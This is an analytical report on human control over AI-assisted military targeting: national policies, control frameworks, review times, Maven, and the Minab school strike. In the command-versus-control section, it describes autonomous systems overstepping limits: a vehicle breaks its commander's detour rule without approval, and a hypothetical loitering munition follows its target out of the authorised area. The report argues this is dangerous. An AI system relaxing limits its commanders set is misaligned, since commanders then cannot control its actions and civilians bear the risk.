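The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may exercise control by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits beforehand on how it operates. The ministry also says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Computer Weekly's 2026 article *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The American directive contains no such pledge, so Britain is firmer about having some human involvement, though just as flexible about when it takes place.

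Around the end of May 2026, the Financial Times reported that British officials were considering looser limits on military AI. According to the Greek news site in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, Al Carns, then Armed Forces Minister, told the newspaper that it had to be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, because adversaries would not be under the same constraints. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described the proposal as lifting a requirement that humans always choose targets, and said other NATO countries were debating similar steps.

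That description makes the existing policy sound stricter than it is, since the 2022 text never required a person to choose each target. Carns said his position did not conflict with government policy and that Britain would keep strict rules. He pointed out that some British missiles can already find and hit targets with limited human intervention. His position is consistent with the policy if removing the human means letting a system fire within limits a commander set an hour earlier. Ministers would have to change the policy if it means using a weapon when nobody has set limits suited to the situation.

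Limits set in advance can also fail. In May, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member, by mistake. Western officials told the Financial Times that Russian electronic warfare might have misled the drones into picking the wrong target. If so, their autonomy failed under the same kind of jamming that makes commanders want it. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that taking people out of targeting decisions could put considerable pressure on the existing legal framework.

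Britain has since changed prime minister once and defence secretary twice, so Carns's remarks may not reflect the present government's intentions. Its spending plans are clearer. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) lists more than £5 billion for military AI systems and £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web. RUSI, a London defence institute, describes the web in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* as a "targeting superstructure" that must connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces.

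On 13 November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that slides about this programme contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". Taken literally, the phrase describes a human on the loop. Its significance depends on which steps it covers. Sending a radar track from a ship to a missile battery without human approval may be what such a network is for. If strikes also went ahead by default, an arrangement that armed forces have mostly kept for air defence would spread to the whole force.

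The ministry still says that weapons need context-appropriate human involvement. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, repeated this in a later parliamentary answer, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. He said that humans must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on the use of force, and must be involved in using weapons that detect, select and engage targets. His answer is consistent with the slides, because a person who intervenes by exception is also involved. To settle the matter, the ministry would have to say which steps run by default and how long a person has to stop them.

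It would also have to say how the policy applies to software. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies for four-year contracts under Asgard, its programme for faster targeting. Computer Weekly reports that their work concerns the "Decide" part of a cycle that runs from sensing to striking. The ministry calls these products decision support. The British rule, like the American senior review, applies to weapons, so it may not cover software that decides which targets an officer sees.

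### France and the Netherlands

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said that France would not entrust decisions over life and death to a machine acting fully autonomously. In 2021 the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee defined a fully autonomous lethal system as one that could change its own rules of operation, including those for attacking targets, and act without any assessment of the situation by commanders. The committee said that France should renounce such weapons, but it accepted partially autonomous systems, which may identify and attack targets only under conditions and within limits of time and space that commanders have set.

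The same weapon can therefore count as autonomous under American rules and only partially autonomous under French ones. A drone that selects and attacks vehicles by itself, inside an area that a commander has marked out, meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon, but French rules could permit it. France categorically bans weapons that can rewrite their own orders, though few officers would want a weapon that could change the orders they gave it. The French rule is easier to check, because engineers can inspect whether software is able to alter its own limits more easily than they can test whether a level of judgment was "appropriate".

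In 2016 the Dutch government accepted the advice of two expert councils that autonomous weapons must remain under meaningful human control. It also accepted that people could exercise this control in a "wider loop", by choosing the targets, the weapon and the area, and weighing the danger to civilians, before they activate the system. A Dutch commander may therefore comply without approving each shot, but must know enough about the weapon and the surroundings to foresee what it is likely to hit. This makes the Dutch policy the strictest of the four on paper, because approval without that knowledge would not satisfy it.

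### One drone-defence system under three rules

A multinational unit might guard an air base with three identical anti-drone batteries, one American, one British and one Dutch. Each battery can either require an operator's approval for every shot or fire automatically while an operator watches. The table applies the three countries' published policies to this example. The crews' orders would be secret and might be stricter.

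| | American crew | British crew | Dutch crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones attack in large numbers; an operator is watching | Automatic fire is possible without senior review, because a supervised weapon is defending a crewed base against objects | Automatic fire is possible if the commander's limits suit the situation | Automatic fire is possible if the commander can foresee what the battery is likely to hit |
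| Jamming cuts off the operator | The exemption no longer fits; using the battery this way needs prior senior review | Limits set in advance may be enough | Limits set in advance may be enough, but only if they are narrow |
| The battery moves to an ammunition depot with nobody in it | The exemption for crewed bases does not apply, so automatic fire needs senior review | The same test applies as at the base | The same test applies as at the base |
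| The system detects the van that launched the drones | An operator may select the van; an automatic attack needs senior review | Involvement must suit a target with people inside | An automatic attack is hard to justify unless the commander foresaw such a target |

All three crews could use automatic fire in the first situation. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that automatic air defences, including Britain's Phalanx gun, have been in use for over 20 years, and cites an estimate that 89 countries have them.

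The batteries may not stay identical. In September Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone equipment and limited legal reviews of weapons to 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He reissued the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The department says the memo does not change the rules for operational use. But the American crew could receive new software months before neighbouring crews, and the unit's commander would then have to know how each version behaves.

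Suppose a civilian air corridor runs beside the Dutch sector, so the Dutch government orders its crew to approve every shot. Thirty drones approach, ten in each sector, and the batteries have 60 seconds to fire. In automatic mode a battery launches an interceptor every four seconds, so the American and British batteries each fire at their ten drones in 40 seconds. The Dutch operator needs eight seconds to approve each shot and approves only seven in time, which leaves three drones. The other two batteries can each launch five more interceptors in their remaining 20 seconds. If the three drones are within their range, the unit can stop the whole attack without making the Dutch crew switch to automatic mode.

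Under this solution, the most permissive rule determines what the batteries shoot at wherever they cover the same airspace. The Dutch operator may have held fire on one of the three objects because it looked like a light aircraft that had strayed from the corridor. The American battery detects the same object, which meets its own conditions for automatic fire, and shoots it down. The Dutch battery had a human in the loop, but that person's refusal did not prevent the shot. It could have done so only if it had reached the other crews as an order to hold fire. The commander would have to set up that link before the attack, and Washington and London would have to agree that a Dutch operator can stop their weapons.

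## When does a human's approval amount to control?

The Dutch operator in the last example had a screen, a button and the right to refuse, but the stray aircraft was still lost. Approving an attack can also give a human no control over it. In the earlier example of 100 proposed targets, ten of them wrong, the officer who accepted the whole list was in the loop for every attack, but the same 100 attacks would have followed if the headquarters had sent the list straight to the strike crews.

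An officer's approval amounts to control when the officer would have refused a bad proposal from the AI. That depends on how much the officer can see, how long they have to decide, what happens to them if they say no, and other conditions that officers seldom choose.

A government may include a person in a decision mainly to satisfy a policy. Delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have discussed this problem as "nominal human control", according to *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish from the British defence laboratory Dstl. The person may become a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

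### From Article 36 to tracking and tracing

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a briefing paper that November, it proposed that the people behind an attack should have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. It also proposed that a person should have to take a positive action to start the attack, and that those responsible should be accountable for the result. Someone who presses "approve" has taken a positive action but may not have had adequate information. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) summarise the group's view as being that who presses the button matters less than whether that person can interpret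 the information behind it.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea of meaningful human control in a 2016 briefing paper for the advocacy group Article 36. They named four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene; and accountability to a certain standard. The first element makes engineers partly responsible for control, since even an alert operator cannot control a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. Later definitions include much of the same content. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews that found four common requirements: trained and informed operators, a means of intervening in time, tested and predictable systems, and a framework of accountability.

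To find out what such lists have in common, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted a theory of free will and moral responsibility and arrived at two necessary conditions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) use a thermometer to explain these conditions in *Meaningful human control*.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system, including the people in it, to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature because it rises with the temperature and stays put when only the humidity changes. A targeting process tracks an officer's reasons if a strike on a missile launcher would go ahead in an empty field but not with a school bus parked alongside. If the software does not detect buses and the officer has no time to look for them, the bus does not affect the strike, which then tracks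 the software's confidence score regardless of what the officer believes about protecting children.

The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour and possible effects can be traced back to at least one person who helps design or use it and who has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. An engineer may know exactly how the recognition software fails but nothing about who counts as a lawful target, and an officer may have the opposite problem. If each assumes that the other has the missing knowledge, nobody meets the condition.

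A weapon could meet both conditions while nobody watches it, because neither condition refers to a button or the moment of firing. A process could also fail both despite having a human approval at every step. The theory is therefore better than the loop labels for spotting empty approvals, but it is harder to apply. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask how designers should identify the relevant person, and in an alliance there may be several. When the Dutch operator held fire and the American crew's orders permitted a shot, the air defence system could not respond to both governments' reasons.

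### A checklist for control

NATO's researchers have tried to make the idea easier to use. Boardman and McNeish report that one team described six dimensions of control: freedom to choose among courses of action, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. A later research group condensed these into a working description, under which people have control if they can make informed choices "in sufficient time" to influence an AI system, either to bring about a desired effect or to prevent an unwanted one. This description is a basis for research and does not bind NATO's members.

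These proposals overlap enough to yield five questions about any person who is supposed to control an attack:

- Information: does the person have accurate facts about the target and its surroundings, including some that did not come from the software?
- Time: can the person weigh those facts before it is too late to change anything?
- Understanding: does the person know the system well enough to foresee where it is likely to go wrong?
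- Authority to refuse: may the person say no without being punished for it?
- Effect on the outcome: does a refusal stop or change the attack?

Each answer is a matter of degree, and a good answer to one question cannot make up for a very bad answer to another. An officer with excellent intelligence and a week to study a target still has no control over the strike if it goes ahead after the officer refuses it. Accountability is not on the list, although most of the definitions include it, because holding people to account after an attack gives them no power over it beforehand. The threat of a trial may make an officer more careful, but being careful does not help much when the officer has only five seconds to decide.

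### A ranked list and a loitering munition

Suppose an analyst has an hour to work through a ranked list of 60 targets. For each one, the screen shows an image, a label such as "missile launcher" and a confidence score. Superiors compare analysts by how many targets each approves, and any target an analyst rejects goes back on the list for the next shift.

A commander is preparing to launch a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one looks for air defence radars, and nobody will approve its final dive. The commander limits it to 12 square kilometres and 20 minutes, after which it must crash in an empty field. Staff have watched the area for two days, found a radar there and seen no civilian traffic.

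| | Analyst with the ranked list | Commander with the loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | An image and a score, both from the software | Two days of observation from several sources, but nothing new after launch |
| Time | One minute per target | Several hours before launch, none afterwards |
| Understanding | Sees the score but not what raises or lowers it | Has read the test results and knows which vehicles the munition confuses with radars |
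| Authority to refuse | Exists on paper, but refusals hurt the analyst's record | Can cancel the launch or tighten the limits |
| Effect on the outcome | The next shift may approve the same target | Without a launch there is no attack |

The commander approves none of the individual dives but has more control over what happens than the analyst, who approves every target. Much of that control comes from the narrow limits on where and for how long the munition can search. Suppose tests show that the munition mistakes one lorry in 50 for a radar vehicle. This error hardly matters where there are no lorries. If the commander instead allows 60 square kilometres and four hours, the munition searches five times as much ground for twelve times as long. If 100 lorries use a road through the larger area in that time, and the munition inspects each of them once, the commander should expect it to mistake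 about two for radar vehicles.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists this kind of restriction, under the name "context control", as one of five facets of control, alongside awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target), predictability and accountability. A commander who restricts the context also makes the weapon more predictable. Boardman and McNeish add that control in advance may be the only kind available when an enemy jams communications, when a defence must react too fast for a person, or when there are more machines than people to watch them. But whoever sets the limits must consider beforehand the moral and legal problems that may come up.

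The commander's control is also weakest after launch. If a bus full of evacuees enters the area in minute 15, nobody can call the munition back. An analyst could control each strike more closely than any commander could by drawing a box on a map, if the analyst had ten minutes for each target, a live camera feed that the software had not filtered, and the power to remove a target for good by refusing it. Commanders can also combine the two methods by setting a narrow area and requiring an operator to confirm the target while the link holds.

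### Control over decision support

Most of the debate about meaningful human control has concerned autonomous weapons, and the analyst's software is not a weapon. Amoroso and colleagues propose extending the standard to decision-support systems. They start from a 2021 position paper on autonomous weapons by the International Committee of the Red Cross. As they summarize it, people must be able to judge whether a weapon will strike only legitimate military targets and to intervene if necessary, which requires limits on the duration, scope and scale of its use.

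Their version for decision support addresses a different danger, that the software will give people a false picture of the world. Decision-makers must be able to check whether the software's detections are real, form a considered judgment about its recommendation, estimate the real effects of acting on it, and filter out bad advice. The authors argue that these requirements are needed even though a person already makes the final decision, because that person is there partly to catch the system's errors and cannot do so without the time and means to find them.

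Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a shortage of time. In nuclear early warning, the shortage is inherent, because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Advocates hope that AI will detect a launch sooner, giving leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people will spend extra time checking the software's warning. If the software detects a launch three minutes sooner but its warning takes five minutes longer to check, leaders have two minutes less to decide. The paper gives good reasons to expect some delay, such as opaque reasoning and errors that no human observer would make, but it gives no timings. Officers also have to check warnings from existing sensors, so it remains unclear whether AI would leave leaders less time overall.

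In their other case, superiors create the shortage of time. Anonymous Israeli sources told +972 Magazine and Local Call that reviewers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to confirm the person was male. Another source said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. The Israeli military has disputed this account of how it uses such systems. If the account is accurate, the reviewers failed the checklist on information as well as time, because a man's sex does not show whether he is a fighter.

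The distinction is useful for NATO because it separates time pressure imposed by an enemy from time pressure a headquarters imposes on itself. When twelve drones are 90 seconds away, no order can give the crew another minute. The analyst with 60 targets has a minute for each only because somebody decided how many analysts to employ and how many targets to approve that day. A commander who calls this self-imposed pressure unavoidable should have to explain what would go wrong if approving the list took until the evening.

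Pressure from superiors also affects the authority to refuse. An operator who wrongly overrides the software may take the blame personally, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the software. Refusing can therefore be riskier for the operator's career, even if the rules permit it. One proposal is to design interfaces, command structures and training to counter these pressures, with the requirements preferably set by treaty. If states will not agree to one, the requirements would go in national doctrine and military manuals instead.

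### Where the law needs a human judge

Three duties in the law of armed conflict require judgments that software can inform but cannot be held responsible for. The first, distinction, forbids directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects. Software may recognise a lorry correctly, but whether the lorry is a lawful target depends on whether it is carrying shells or flour, and sometimes on what its owner is about to do with it.

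The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit. A program can estimate that eight people live beside a bridge, but somebody still has to decide whether destroying the bridge is worth the danger to them. The answer may change once the enemy's tanks have crossed.

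Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. None of these duties explicitly requires a person to approve every shot. A commander can make the necessary judgments in advance for an area and a period, as long as the facts behind them are likely to stay true. The duty to cancel is the hardest to meet with a munition that nobody can recall, which is another reason to keep its search short.

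Amoroso and colleagues argue that the reported practice in Gaza violates the duty of precaution, which follows if the reports are accurate and a longer check was feasible. They also argue that, because the system reportedly marked the wrong people in about 10 per cent of cases, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it was not allowed to attack. This second argument is weaker on its own, because the law does not require an error-free method, human intelligence officers also make mistakes, and people wrongly marked are not necessarily attacked. It becomes much stronger if the people in charge knew the error rate and cut short the review that could have lowered it.

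When a strike from the ranked list kills the wrong person, the analyst's approval is the easiest decision to find in the records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, more of the responsibility belongs to the superiors who allowed one minute for each target, and perhaps to developers who hid a known weakness. Criminal courts may not go as far, because they usually need proof of intent or knowledge. After a series of honest mistakes, a state can therefore be responsible for an unlawful attack while no individual is guilty of a crime.

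### Vagueness, double standards and existing duties

Critics complain that nobody can say exactly when control becomes meaningful. Boardman and McNeish report that some states, and the legal scholar Kwik, consider the phrase "meaningful human control" too ambiguous for law or policy. Diplomats have tried "appropriate", "sufficient" and "substantive" control, and have replaced "control" with "judgment", "involvement" or "supervision". The UN's expert group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues, but that wording is not obviously clearer.

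Defenders can reply that the law of war already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which states and courts interpret over time. This is a fair but partial answer, because armed forces keep most targeting records secret and few attacks ever reach a court. A better remedy is to set figures for the checklist for each system and use, which NATO's test centres would need anyway. A single figure for all weapons would not work, because a two-minute review may be too short before striking a building full of people and impossible when intercepting an incoming rocket.

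A second complaint is that requiring meaningful human control holds autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than weapons armies already use. Gunners fire at coordinates 20 kilometres away without seeing the target, and a cruise missile may fly for an hour after launch. Critics ask why a loitering munition should need closer control if these practices are acceptable.

The five questions also apply to the gun, but the answers differ. Gunners choose a point and know roughly how far from it their shells may fall. A loitering munition may strike anywhere in its search area, depending on what it recognises there, so the commander needs narrower limits to have the same control over the result. Some older weapons, such as anti-personnel mines, do badly by this standard. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, perhaps years after soldiers laid it. Most states have joined a treaty banning these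 mines, although several NATO members near Russia have recently left it.

But critics are right to object to a double standard. Rejecting a well-tested munition with narrow limits does not protect civilians if the army then fires unguided rockets into the same square kilometre.

Some lawyers and officers also consider the concept of "meaningful human control" unnecessary, because commanders already have legal duties. Hepworth and colleagues come close to this view. They point out that human decisions always precede the use of a weapon, so people remain responsible even when the weapon acts by itself. A court could find that a commander who allowed one minute for each target had neglected precautions, without using the phrase "meaningful human control". But while the chain of command shows where to look for a responsible person, it does not ensure that anyone in it had the facts, time and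 power to prevent the mistake. The checklist is most useful before an attack, when the commander can still add analysts or shorten the target list.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with "meaningful human command". They argue that close supervision wastes the speed of autonomous systems, depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and conflicts with mission command, NATO's official command philosophy. Under mission command, a commander sets the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to work within a commander's intent in a similar way. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who suggested instructions modelled on the ones patients write for their doctors in case they can no longer speak for themselves.

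They illustrate the idea with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone, it takes the detour without waiting for approval, to save the casualty's life. The commander approves the detour once the message gets through.

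The paper presents this as disciplined initiative, which is probably right for an ambulance. Waiting by the tree could have killed the soldier, and the detour added a little time and some wear on the vehicle. But the commander approved the choice when the vehicle was already on its way, too late for a refusal to undo it.

The same freedom would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose the radar drives out of the 12 square kilometres and onto the road with the lorries. The loitering munition loses its link and follows the radar, because the commander intended to destroy it. But the commander judged the attack lawful assuming no lorries would be nearby, and the munition has left the area where that was true. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to stay within certified limits, but their vehicle relaxes one of the commander's limits when it conflicts with the mission.

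Delegating to a machine, like automatic fire, removes the second look that a junior officer would give the target. A lieutenant who chased the radar onto the road would also have a legal duty not to attack the lorries, and might have to explain the decision to a court. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander cannot have the mutual trust with a machine that exists with a subordinate, only confidence in how the machine will perform. For a weapon, that confidence has to include knowing which limits will always hold, even if that means the radar gets away.

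## How fast is AI-supported targeting, and how long does it leave for review?

American officials say software can now do in minutes much of the work on a target list that used to take staff hours. They have disclosed far less about how long people spend checking each target. The analyst in the earlier example had a minute for each of 60 targets. If faster software makes the list longer and the headquarters adds no analysts, each target will get less than a minute.

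### How Maven processes a target

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the best-documented example. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to help analysts cope with huge amounts of video. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew under pressure from its employees, as Defense One (2026) recounts, and Palantir took over. Maven is a decision-support system, so officers keep the formal decision. Work on a target goes through five stages:

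1. Data fusion: Maven brings satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals into one interface.
2. Detection: computer vision (software that has learned to recognise objects in images) highlights possible targets for an analyst to review.
3. Nomination and ranking: possible targets go on a list, and the software helps to sort them by importance.
4. Pairing: the software recommends a weapon for each target and assembles a strike package, which is a plan for the attack.
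5. Approval: Maven passes the request up the chain of command and, if an officer approves it, on to the unit that will fire. Analysts later record the damage in the same system.

Detection has been a weak point. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has changed since then, and its users can help correct it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

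If the 60 per cent figure still held, and meant that 60 of every 100 labels were right, analysts would have to find the 40 wrong ones. The software's confidence scores might not help them. An experimental targeting program that the US Air Force tried in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90 per cent.

### The steps that stay slow

Software speeds up searching, sorting and passing on information, but it does much less to speed up steps that depend on new evidence, physical movement or a difficult judgment.

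| Step | What software shortens | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and locating the target | Searching images and merging reports | Getting a new image, if no satellite or drone is overhead |
| Preparing the list | Comparing targets with the operation's aims and ranking them | Finding out whether an old record is still true |
| Choosing a weapon | Comparing ranges, warheads and availability | Moving the weapon within range |
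| Legal and policy review | Retrieving records and drafting text | Weighing harm to civilians against military advantage |
| Strike | Sending coordinates to the crew | The weapon's flight |
| Assessment | Comparing images from before and after | Waiting for a clear view of the damage |

In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. A lawful strike on an enemy commander might still end secret ceasefire talks he is taking part in. Software can remind staff about the talks, but somebody has to decide how much they matter.

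Shortening the other steps also makes review look slower. Suppose that preparing a list takes five hours and reviewing it takes three. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes, the total falls from eight hours to just over three. Review still takes three hours, but its share of the total rises from 38 to 97 per cent. A commander who wants to go even faster will have to look for ways to shorten the review, because the other steps take almost no time.

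### NATO's version

NATO has bought its own version of Maven, called MSS NATO. NCIA, the alliance's communications agency, finalised the deal with Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined the requirement (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The agency calls the procurement one of the fastest in the alliance's history. NATO did not disclose the price (Breaking Defense, 2025).

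The system serves Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. Its uses include planning and "intelligence fusion and targeting", and it contains large language models, which process and produce text. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that NATO had installed it at its supreme headquarters in Belgium and at the joint force command in Brunssum, the Netherlands. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reported in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) that staff in Norway began training in August 2025 to use it in the alliance's largest exercises.

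Vice Admiral Morley said of the system in the Janes report, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." In its statement, the agency promises "accelerated decision-making" but gives no figure for the time saved and no minimum time for review. Under Allied doctrine, targets in the deliberate process still go to a validation board, so the same officers and lawyers would have to review a longer target list unless NATO added staff.

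### Twenty people and two thousand

The most widely cited measure of Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers find and identify possible targets, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to units. The exercises start as simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

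Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Her study explains how the army built Maven but omits operational details by design, so the comparison is hard to check. Staff in an exercise also know that misidentifying a target will not kill any civilians.

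The comparison is of staff numbers, but writers sometimes turn it into a claim about speed. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold cut was in staff, from 2,000 people to 20. If both cells handled the same number of targets over the same period, each target got about a hundredth of the human working time but was not necessarily processed any sooner. Some of the lost time was probably spent on dispensable work such as retyping coordinates and chasing permissions, but the figures do not show how much was spent examining targets.

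Army leaders hope to go further, with units making 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else for that hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. If two people had to agree on every target, each would have 36 seconds per decision.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The pace therefore dropped sharply after the opening day, to roughly 400 to 450 targets a day until 11 March and about 280 a day after that. Strike counts are not interchangeable with target counts, as Israel made more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, an Israeli military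 official said in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Senior American officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare target lists, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The investigation's sources were officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry.

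*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports a larger claim by Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directed the American campaign. He said that AI cut processes that had taken hours or even days to seconds, and that a human always made the final decision about what to strike and when. He and the officials may have been describing different tasks, and neither account includes how long the final decision took.

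Maven also included Anthropic's language model, Claude. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, says the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates. Defense One cautions against calling the whole system "Claude-based", because the model is only one part of Maven.

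Drafting the justification may matter as much as ranking the targets. A lawyer who receives a finished justification has to look for what it omits. If Claude wrote it from the same records that put the target on the list, an error in those records will appear in both the list and the justification.

War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure is the average interval between strikes, and it would equal the review time only if a single team had reviewed every target, one after another, within those 24 hours. Ten teams working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes per target.

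Staff also review many targets before a war begins. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Central Command maintains a target list compiled over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise it, and that people check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before this war, and that staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The typical review therefore probably took longer than 86 seconds, but no published data show how much longer.

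### The school at Minab

One of the targets on the first day was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg investigation; other counts are higher. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed it as a military facility.

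Evidence of the change had been available for years. Walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. One American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military had used seven-year-old imagery, though even imagery of that age could have shown the pitch.

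The officials blamed old intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to the teams that try to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on Maven. Some staff had expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work.

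Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. A review by one was customary but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the error.

Former officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, since the compound had probably been on the target list long before the war. This is compatible with the Bloomberg account, because people could have supplied the wrong classification and Maven could then have helped move the site onto the list for the first day. No published reporting shows that software decided by itself to attack a school.

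American forces also made such mistakes before they used AI on this scale. Crootof (2026), writing for Lawfare, compares Minab with a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and an August 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. One error among more than 1,000 targets does not prove that Maven made errors more likely. But if the error rate stays the same, a force that attacks ten times as many targets will make ten times as many mistakes.

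More review time alone might not have saved the school. Confidence in the classification reportedly stayed high through several human reviews, and another officer looking at the same record would probably have approved it too. But an officer who spent five minutes searching for the site online might have found the school's website.

The Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike in Iran began in March 2026, and officials have said for months that it is nearly complete. In mid-October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that senior officials intended to withhold the report at least until after the elections. Most of what outsiders know about the inquiry's findings therefore comes from anonymous officials. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of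 completion. In September, UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

### Seconds per target in Gaza

Anonymous sources reported a review time of 20 seconds per person for the Lavender system in Gaza, which is the best-known figure. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, drawing on the same reporting, says that lower-level operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and could not meaningfully check the lists.

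The Israeli military disputes this account, and Kahn and colleagues consider the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Their objection appears in a footnote to a study of American cadets, and they say the wider controversy is outside its scope. The claim itself rests on a few anonymous sources, who cannot establish what was normal across an army. Timed records could show how long operators took to review targets, but none are public.

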